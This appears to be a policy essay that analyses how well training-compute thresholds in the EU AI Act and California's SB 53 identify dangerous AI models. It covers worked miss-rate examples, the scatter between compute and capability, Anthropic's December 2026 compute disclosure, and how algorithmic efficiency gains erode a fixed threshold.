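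The purpose of a law determines how much of the chain from compute to harm to measure. The EU's test for systemic risk concerns capability, so a European regulator could reasonably stop at capability. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and property damage, so a full measure for that law has to include harm.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends a narrower purpose for the threshold, which is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A miss would then be any model in the top 20 that falls below the line. This is easier to measure because someone only has to rank the models, not decide which are dangerous. But a threshold could pass this test perfectly whether 50 models were dangerous that year or none.

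### A worked example

A simple model shows how the two fractions behave. It measures everything in powers of ten of compute:

- c is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, so 10^25 FLOP is 25 and each additional 1 means ten times as much.
- e is the average gain in algorithmic efficiency since lawmakers wrote the rule. It starts at 0, and it reaches 1 when developers on average need only a tenth of the compute for the same capability.
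- u is the model's own departure from the average. It is positive for a developer with better data or methods than its competitors. Across all models it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.
- d is the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

The sum c + e + u is the logarithm of the model's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. The model is dangerous if

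c + e + u ≥ d

so u has to be at least d − c − e. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of this is

Φ((c + e − d)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

In this example, d = 26, so an average developer needs 10^26 FLOP to build a dangerous model. The legal threshold is also 26, so the rule covers models at 26 and above. There are 1,000 models at each of five sizes, with e = 0 and σ = 0.3.

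| c | Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that a model is dangerous | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Almost 0 | 0 | 1,000 | No |
| 25 | 10^25 | 0.04% | 0 | 1,000 | No |
| 25.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.8% | 48 | 952 | No |
| 26 | 10^26 | 50% | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| 26.5 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 95.2% | 952 | 48 | Yes |

The rule misses 48 of the 1,500 dangerous models, so the miss rate is about 3%. It covers 2,000 models, of which 548 are harmless, so the false alarm share is about 27%. Nearly all the errors come from models near the threshold. The group at 26 alone accounts for 500 of the 548 false alarms.

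The value of σ is an assumption for illustration. At 0.3, about two-thirds of models have an effective compute within a factor of two of the average for their size. If the spread is wider, both errors increase, and the miss rate increases faster:

| σ | Typical departure from the average | Miss rate | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Factor of 1.3 | Almost 0 | 25% |
| 0.3 | Factor of 2 | 3% | 27% |
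| 0.5 | Factor of 3.2 | 12% | 33% |
| 1 | Factor of 10 | 31% | 40% |

The mix of models also affects both measures. Large models are rarer than small ones, so it would be more realistic to make each group half the size of the next smaller one. With σ back at 0.3, this gives a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm share of 35%, although neither the threshold nor the link between compute and capability has changed. A miss rate therefore depends on both the rule and the models that exist at the time, so regulators should be careful about using one from another year or country.

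### Developers choose their compute

Farmers cannot control the rain and can at most tamper with the gauges that measure it. Two Colorado farmers pleaded guilty over such a scheme and agreed to pay over $6.5 million. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, the conspirators covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone and cut their wires to collect on rainfall-based insurance.

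Developers could do something similar by misreporting their compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Developers can also change the quantity itself, which farmers cannot do. A farmer gains from setting off the trigger, so cheating leads to payments without losses, whereas a developer gains from staying below the threshold, so gaming it leads to misses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that compute thresholds could encourage this. Cohere is an AI developer with its own interest in the rules, but the concern is reasonable.

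Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. In the worked example, this is a good answer for the largest models. A developer planning a model at 26.5 would have to cut its compute by 68% to get below the threshold, which would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 95% to about 50%.

That answer is poor for models that start near the threshold. If the developers of all 1,000 models at 26 cut their compute by slightly over 2%, to 25.99, the chance that each model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49%. But the rule no longer covers any of them, and the miss rate rises from 3% to 36%. The false alarm share falls from 27% to 5%, so a regulator who looked only at the covered models would think the rule had improved.

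Gaming also breaks the formula's assumption that a model's departure from the average is unrelated to its compute. A developer with an unusually efficient method gives up the least by staying below the threshold, so the models just under it may be more capable than their compute suggests. The true miss rate would then be higher than the formula gives.

### Scrutiny instead of money

A compute threshold is meant to make someone look at a model before any harm occurs, whereas an insurance payment makes up for some of a loss afterward. The threshold is therefore more like forecast-based financing, in which aid agencies release money for early action when a weather forecast reaches a set probability. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) evaluates such triggers by counting hits, misses and false alarms. In British case studies, flooding followed only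 9 of 36 advisories, so anyone who acted on every advisory would have done so in vain 75% of the time.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the action they trigger. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct, raising awareness would be the only feasible response. A flood drill can be useful even if no flood comes, but a needless evacuation is expensive. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people, but the dykes held. By the same reasoning, a false alarm share of 27% seems easy to accept when the rule requires a web page and incident reports, and harder when it requires months of evaluations.

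Scrutiny is also less certain protection than money. A covered model becomes safer only if the evaluators find the danger and someone acts on it. In the worked example, the threshold misses only 3% of dangerous models, but if evaluators find the danger in 80% of the dangerous models they examine, the system as a whole misses 23%.

Errors are harder to count when scrutiny succeeds. Scrutiny may well change whether a model does harm, whereas clearing the drains does not change how much it rains. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and removes it before release, the model will look like a false alarm because it was covered and hurt nobody. A rule that worked perfectly would seem to have covered only harmless models. The regulator can avoid this by counting the dangerous capabilities that evaluators find before the developer adds safeguards, instead of counting later harm.

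### Too few catastrophes to learn from

The Indian miss rate came from 148 bad years. Regulators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a few years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the EU's main threshold. Even if none of them ever causes a catastrophe, and each is an independent test, that result would still be consistent with a risk of almost 9% per model at the 95% confidence level.

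Testing a single model for rarer harms also takes many more samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To clear the model, the regulator needs at least 915 test samples if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, the first number is well within reach of current practice and the last is out of reach. Testers can at least run more tests on the same model, but a regulator cannot order more frontier models to get a larger sample.

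Pooling gave Morsink and colleagues enough bad years to analyze, but it would help less with AI. Models from the same year tend to share training methods, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and these methods change much faster than farming methods do.

Deriving a threshold from harm therefore relies heavily on expert judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, and it proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks while acknowledging important uncertainties. It found less data for biological risks, where a key missing input is experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. These are capability thresholds, so replacing compute with a better index would not remove the need for this judgment. The link between compute and capability is easier to study because every tested model adds a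 data point, whether or not it causes harm.

### False assurance

Clarke's point that index cover makes the worst outcome worse also applies to regulators. Their equivalent of the premium is mostly staff time and attention. If the threshold leads a regulator to watch models below it less closely, a dangerous model in that group is more likely to go unnoticed than it would be with no threshold.

Suppose a regulator without a threshold would notice 30% of dangerous models, whatever their size. With a threshold, it notices 90% of those above the line but only 10% of those below, because its staff are busy with the covered companies. It then notices 87% of all dangerous models at a miss rate of 3%, and 61% at the 36% miss rate that resulted from gaming. The total falls below 30% only when the miss rate passes 75%. In this example, the threshold is a large improvement overall at both miss rates,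 but it reduces the chance of noticing a dangerous model below the line from 30% to 10%.

A regulator who cared only about that worst case would reject the threshold, just as Clarke's most cautious farmer rejects the insurance policy. This seems too extreme for a public authority, which should also care about how many dangerous models it catches. The analogy is also imperfect, because a farmer must pay the premium to be insured, while a regulator can adopt a threshold and still watch smaller models. Funding that work separately would remove much of the problem.

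Other people may rely on the threshold too. Angela might not have taken out her loan without the insurance. Similarly, a company that buys an AI model may test it less if it knows the model is exempt from the frontier rules, even though the exemption may only mean that the training run was small.

A model's training compute also stays the same after release, but what people can do with the model may change. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers compute thresholds a useful early screen but not a way to govern what happens after training. If users let a model work longer on each problem, it may succeed at tasks it failed when the developer first tested it, and its training compute will still be below the threshold.

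## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Training compute is a good guide to capability when models' compute differs a thousandfold, but a much poorer one when it differs by a factor of three, as is common among models close to a legal threshold. The worked example in the last section assumed that about two-thirds of models perform as if they had used between half and twice their actual compute. Measurements of real models suggest a wider spread. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that some models that advanced the frontier that year had used less compute than California's threshold.

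### Models of the same period

The most thorough measurement comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

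log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is everything particular to the model. Because the equation includes the period, it compares models of roughly the same age.

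Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and about 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. If these shares were ordinary R² values, the correlations would be about 0.57 and 0.67, far below the 0.9 that accountants want from a fuel hedge. The simple correlations may be somewhat higher, because the method splits shared variation among overlapping causes. But in every sample, all the causes together left 32% to 47% of the variation unexplained.

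Mertens and colleagues also expressed the remainder as a factor of compute. Among models that the same developer trained with the same amount of compute and released in the same period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th would with 41 times the compute. That could mean a score of 65% rather than 35%. On a test of competition mathematics, the factor was 186.

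If the distribution is symmetrical, each of these two models is a factor of 6.4 from the middle. One model in ten would then do at least as well with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP as a typical model does with 10^26. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so a 41-fold gap corresponds to a σ of about 0.63 in the worked example. Using that σ raises the miss rate from 3% to 18% and the false alarm share from 27% to 36%.

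The right σ for a legal threshold could be smaller than 0.63. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out most post-training, so some models may look efficient only because part of their compute is missing. A model built for programming may score badly on MMLU-Pro and look wasteful even though it does its job well. Most of the 809 models were also much smaller than those the laws target. But the 41-fold gap excludes differences between developers, which a threshold doesn't adjust for. By the same estimates, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Although 0.63 is a rough figure, 0.3 looks too low.

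Compute explains much more in another result from the same study, which attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to it, but that result addresses a different question. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the equation to calculate how much of each score was due to compute. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, so even a 41-fold difference in efficiency is small by comparison.

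The correlation between compute and effective compute also rises with the range of compute in the sample. If σ is 0.63 and the models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 5,000-fold range, the correlation is about 0.86. If the models all lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it is only about 0.42, and compute accounts for 17% of the variation. Compute can therefore drive AI progress and still be a poor way to sort models trained with similar amounts of it.

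### Less compute, more capability

MMLU-Pro covers only some abilities, and the best models eventually answer nearly everything on such a test correctly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

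expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It does not use compute, so the index is a fair way to check how closely compute tracks capability.

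On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 2.09, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. The gain equals about a year of progress in less than six months, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, where each additional operation added more capability, but could not yet scale it up enough to match GPT-4.5's total training compute.

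*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) makes a similar argument using R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as much larger American models. Training its base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if reinforcement learning added a fifth, the total would be less than half of the EU's main threshold. If R1 was among the most advanced models of its day, as its reputation suggests, the threshold would have missed a model that met the EU's own definition.

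Ideally, one would sort all recent models into a two-by-two table, as Morsink and colleagues did with Indian harvests, by whether compute is above or below the threshold and whether capability is above or below a chosen level. Capability scores are available, but most compute figures are not, because the leading American companies rarely publish them. Individual pairs such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. They don't show how often this happens, because people notice the surprising cases.

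A regulator who worries about misses should also care more about the best model at each level of compute than about the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this ceiling from the top scores that models reach after post-training. The ceiling rises steadily with compute, whereas among models that have only been pre-trained, the larger run often has the lower score. This supports the use of thresholds, because it means that compute limits what a developer can achieve with the methods available at the time, even if many developers fall short of the limit.

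The same paper suggests that compute tracks specialized abilities less closely. Three underlying dimensions account for about 95% of the variation in the scores it examines, but only the first clearly rises with pre-training compute. Ho and colleagues likewise found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The dangers lawmakers list, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, depend on particular skills, and a model could be unusually good at one of these for its compute.

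Another comparison uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, matched task lengths from the evaluator METR with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the fivefold increase came from the methods.

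Capability scores also contain errors. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the published version of its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Some of the apparent scatter between compute and capability must come from this kind of measurement error, which better testing would reduce.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan first disclosed this on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article mainly about how AI companies could measure progress if they wanted to slow it down. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, repeated it on X that day and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according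 to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might in the future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The same article calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These statements are compatible because a company needs a lot of compute for experiments that find better training methods, and a threshold on the training of one model does not count those experiments.

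Anthropic did not give a total for any model, name the ones below 10^26, or describe its accounting in any detail. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification from McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. The clarification does not settle whether they also include the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

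The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of frontier models' compute, reads the statement as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. On this reading, the models below the threshold include earlier Opus models, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This seems plausible, because an Opus model could have led the field early in the year, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and would then count as having advanced the frontier.

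Scores from Anthropic's own version of the capability index show why the missing compute totals matter. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 175 and GPT-6.2 Astra used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Nesov is right, California's threshold covers all three models. If only Opus 5.5 was below the threshold, it misses one of the three, and if both Claude models were below it, it misses two. The scores are not quite comparable because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, but the compute figures are more uncertain.

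The disclosure probably matters more legally for individual models than for the company. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a safety framework. But the act requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a capable model below that threshold. The disclosure doesn't show that any Claude model is below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of SB 53's. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The disclosure supports that lobbying, but this is a weak reason to doubt it, because the change would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

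### Estimating compute from outside

Both parties to a rainfall policy can read the gauge. With a closed AI model, outsiders have to estimate the index itself, and Nesov's revision shows how fragile the estimates are. The method works backward from what a company charges:

1. The price of the model's output and a guess at the profit margin give the cost of running the model.
2. The cost, together with an assumption about how fully the company uses its chips, gives the number of active parameters.
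3. An assumption about how many tokens the developer used per parameter gives the size of the training data.
4. The rule of thumb from the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens, turns these into training compute.

Nesov had earlier estimated the training compute of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, partly because Anthropic may use its chips less fully than Nesov had thought. The rule of thumb now gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate fell from about three times California's threshold to less than three-quarters of it, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, because the parameter count also determines the number of tokens and so enters the formula twice.

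Academic studies depend on similar guesses. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues calculate that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold from that model to GPT-4.5, which would mean GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI has never published the figure. If the true number were ten times smaller, the equation would attribute 0.79 less of GPT-4.5's log-odds to compute and more to OpenAI's methods. Errors in the compute figures for closed models could also explain part of the 41-fold spread.

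Forecasts of how many models the laws will cover have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The usual compute estimates for one leading developer now seem likely to have been several times too high, so the early numbers may be too high as well.

A regulator can in principle demand the true compute figures. But a company below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so a missing notice could mean that the training run was small, that the company counted differently or that it broke the law. Researchers could calculate the Indian miss rate because they had data on both the payments based on rainfall and the harvests. For the frontier models of 2026, the public has fairly good data on capability but not on compute.

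### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers improved models mostly by training larger ones on more text. They now have several other methods, which differ in how much compute they need, who uses that compute and whether the laws count it.

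Of the ways to make a model more capable, improving its training data takes the least additional compute. Models learn more from clear, varied and accurate text than from repetitive web pages, and removing a bad page can take far less compute than training on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect by training small models with a typical public dataset and a typical open training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025. They combined datasets and recipes from different years and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data improved a model as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the newest recipe as much as 3.7 times. Two developers with the same recipe and compute could therefore train models as different as if one had used 12 times the compute, and the laws would treat them the same because they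 count the operations used to process each token without adjusting for its quality. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than California's threshold, so the size of the effect at the frontier could be quite different.

Reinforcement learning can draw out abilities that a model barely showed after pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it with less than 10% more compute. At its high setting, o1 raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%, and on hard competition mathematics from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is 0.51 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 11 months of frontier progress. Epoch AI says performance would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the additional compute for more pre-training.

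SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, and so does the EU's recital, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment." But both laws simply add up operations, so an operation in reinforcement learning counts the same as one in pre-training, even if it adds far more capability. A regulator who saw only the totals would barely be able to tell GPT-4o and o1 apart.

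Training compute may track capability more closely as developers do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast cannot last long, because the supply of chips will soon limit it. But if reinforcement learning becomes a large share of total training compute, models that rely on it will cross the threshold sooner.

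Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. A developer can use a strong model to generate a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, remove the wrong ones and train a new model on the rest. Epoch AI estimates that generating data with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, used models to create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Synthetic data may help explain why Microsoft looks so efficient in the study by Mertens and colleagues, whose formula counts only the final model's training on the data. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but SB 53 does not mention it, and it is unclear whether the statute's wording covers data made before the training run.

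In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher," usually including the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than plain text. If the teacher assigns 60% to "car" and 30% to "truck," the student learns that the words are similar, which it could not learn from seeing only the word that appeared. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

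A distilled model depends on three amounts of compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its output. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the first. The third resembles synthetic data generation, so the EU's recital might cover it. The teacher's training is harder to deal with, because leaving it out can miss capable students and counting it can cover weak ones. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^24 to train each of 20 students. A rule that ignores the teacher's training treats a student as a minor model even if it has most of the teacher's abilities. A rule that adds the teacher's compute to each student's total covers all 20, including one that can only sort customer emails.

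Epoch AI describes a similar gap for reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited a reward model and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can take considerable compute, but neither law mentions that compute.

The remaining difference arises after training. A reasoning model can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought, making several attempts or checking its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that if a model's score is still rising when an evaluation stops, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. It also finds that newer models make better use of additional computation, so the gap between strong and weak models widens as they are given more. Tools have a similar effect.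 Claude Code, an Anthropic product that gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and software, makes the model far more useful without new training. The laws don't count this later compute, and counting it would be hard because it depends on the customer and keeps growing for as long as the model is in use.

| What raises capability | Does the EU count its compute? | Does SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
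| Better text for pre-training | Only the training on it | Only the training on it |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | Not named |
| Training a teacher model | Not named | Not named |
| Training a reward model | Not named | Not named |
| Longer thinking and tools after release | No | No |

Counting more kinds of compute would close some of these gaps, but Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough, because nobody knows how much capability each kind adds or how the kinds interact. Reinforcement learning, for instance, seems to work better on a stronger base model. Lawmakers could account for steady improvement in pre-training by revising the threshold from time to time, but the training process itself is also changing. Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, as long as someone regularly checks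 that the count includes the main sources of capability.

### Hooker's objection and what happened next

Many of these points predate the laws now in force. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also listed better data, fine-tuning, synthetic data and extra computation at the time of use as ways to improve a model's performance without a larger training run.

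Some of Hooker's evidence was weaker than it looked, because it compared models by their number of parameters. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, only about five times as much. Meta's model was also seven months newer. Unlike a limit on size, a compute threshold takes account of how much compute went into training a small model.

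Heim and Koessler had already conceded the main point two months earlier, when they defended compute only as an inexpensive first filter. This was a good answer at the time because the most capable models were generally also the ones trained with the most compute, so a filter could misclassify many ordinary models and still catch the most capable ones.

OpenAI introduced o1 two months after Hooker's essay, and within a year R1 and GPT-5 had shown how much post-training could change how models ranked in capability. By then Hooker's objection applied to the most capable models, which Heim and Koessler's filter was supposed to find. Anthropic's disclosure is the most serious evidence against the filter so far, because the company says that some models below California's threshold advanced the frontier.

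Hooker's stronger prediction, that thresholds would fail, is harder to judge. With the methods available at a given time, more compute still raises the limit on what developers can do. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered most of the frontier models that a 10^26 threshold may have missed, although R1 would have fallen below both.

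## How fast do better algorithms make a fixed threshold out of date?

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will probably take about 10^25 in one to two years. By then, a developer could build a model with that capability and stay far below California's threshold without trying to avoid the law. This is because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year as training methods improve, which is called efficiency drift. Anson Ho of Epoch AI led two of the main attempts to measure it, which gave estimates of roughly threefold and sixfold a year. Small developers have probably seen slower gains, and in 2026 OpenAI's pre-training began to improve much faster than before.

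### Measuring the drift

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to match an old model's score with newer techniques and compare the compute each required. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example from image recognition. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to equal AlexNet, the best system of 2012, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

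Repeating this with frontier language models would be very expensive, so Ho's team used statistics instead. Their data covered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They began with a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. To add progress over time, the researchers let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

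effective N = N × e^(at)

effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and a and b are the values that best fit the losses of old and new models. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a + b) every year.

The team compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation and showed that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

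This is now history. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and the estimate deliberately leaves out everything developers do after pre-training.

The later estimate comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues, which puts many benchmarks on a single capability scale. The scores are calculated without dates or compute, so they can be used to compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. That compute fell about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. The paper calls its estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, which is fair, since sixfold is close to the fast end of the 2024 interval. Part of the difference is probably because benchmark scores describe finished models, so they include gains from reinforcement learning that a loss on plain text would not capture.

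Both methods require an estimate of how much compute each model used, and for closed models outsiders have to guess. If they overestimate the compute behind recent models, as Anthropic says they have done with Claude, they will underestimate how efficient those models are and how fast a fixed threshold goes out of date.

A third method uses prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen for open models, whose prices are less affected by a company's market power. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. But this estimate reflects the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, so its agreement with the 2024 estimate may be partly luck.

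### The lifetime of a threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g every year, the time until it needs only a tenth as much is

years = 1/log₁₀(g)

At threefold a year this is 1/0.477, or 2.1 years. At sixfold it is 1/0.778, or 1.3 years.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months ago. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would now take about 2.7 × 10^25 at the slower rate and 1.2 × 10^25 at the faster one, which is nearly down to the EU's main threshold.

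The worked example with five groups of models can show how this changes the errors. An average developer at first needed 10^26 FLOP to build a dangerous model, and the law covered models at or above that figure. After a year of sixfold progress, e rises from 0 to 0.78, while the model sizes stay the same and σ remains 0.3.

| c | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous models at the start | Dangerous models after one year | Covered? |
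|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 0 | 8 | No |
| 25 | 10^25 | 0 | 232 | No |
| 25.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 48 | 825 | No |
| 26 | 10^26 | 500 | 995 | Yes |
| 26.5 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 952 | 1,000 | Yes |

The number of dangerous models rises from 1,500 to 3,060, and the rule misses 1,065 of them, which raises the miss rate from about 3% to about 35%. The false alarm share falls from 27% to almost nothing, because nearly every covered model is now dangerous.

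The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a capability needs a tenth of the compute | Miss rate after one year | Miss rate after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 13% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 21% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 35% | 56% |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 43% | 60% |

The last row is somewhat plausible, since *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. The miss rate in this example cannot exceed 60%, because only three of the five equal groups are below the threshold, and at 60% every model in them is dangerous.

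With the last section's wider spread between developers (σ = 0.63), the miss rate starts at 18% and reaches 38% after a year of sixfold progress. So a year of drift at this rate changes the miss rate more than the choice between the two values of σ does.

Developers will also train larger models, which are more likely to cross the threshold. If every developer in the example uses four times as much compute after a year, the middle group moves from 3.2 × 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^26 and comes under the law. The miss rate is then 29% instead of 35%, but the number of missed models increases from 1,065 to about 1,250 because the two groups still below the threshold have also become more capable.

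This result is sensitive to the assumed growth in compute. If compute grows threefold instead of fourfold, the middle group stays just below the threshold and the miss rate is 50%. If only the two largest groups grow, the miss rate remains at 35%, because the law already covered those models and almost all of them were already dangerous. Growth in compute therefore lowers the miss rate only when it moves dangerous models above the threshold, and the well-known forecasts of growth mostly describe the very largest training runs, which were already above it.

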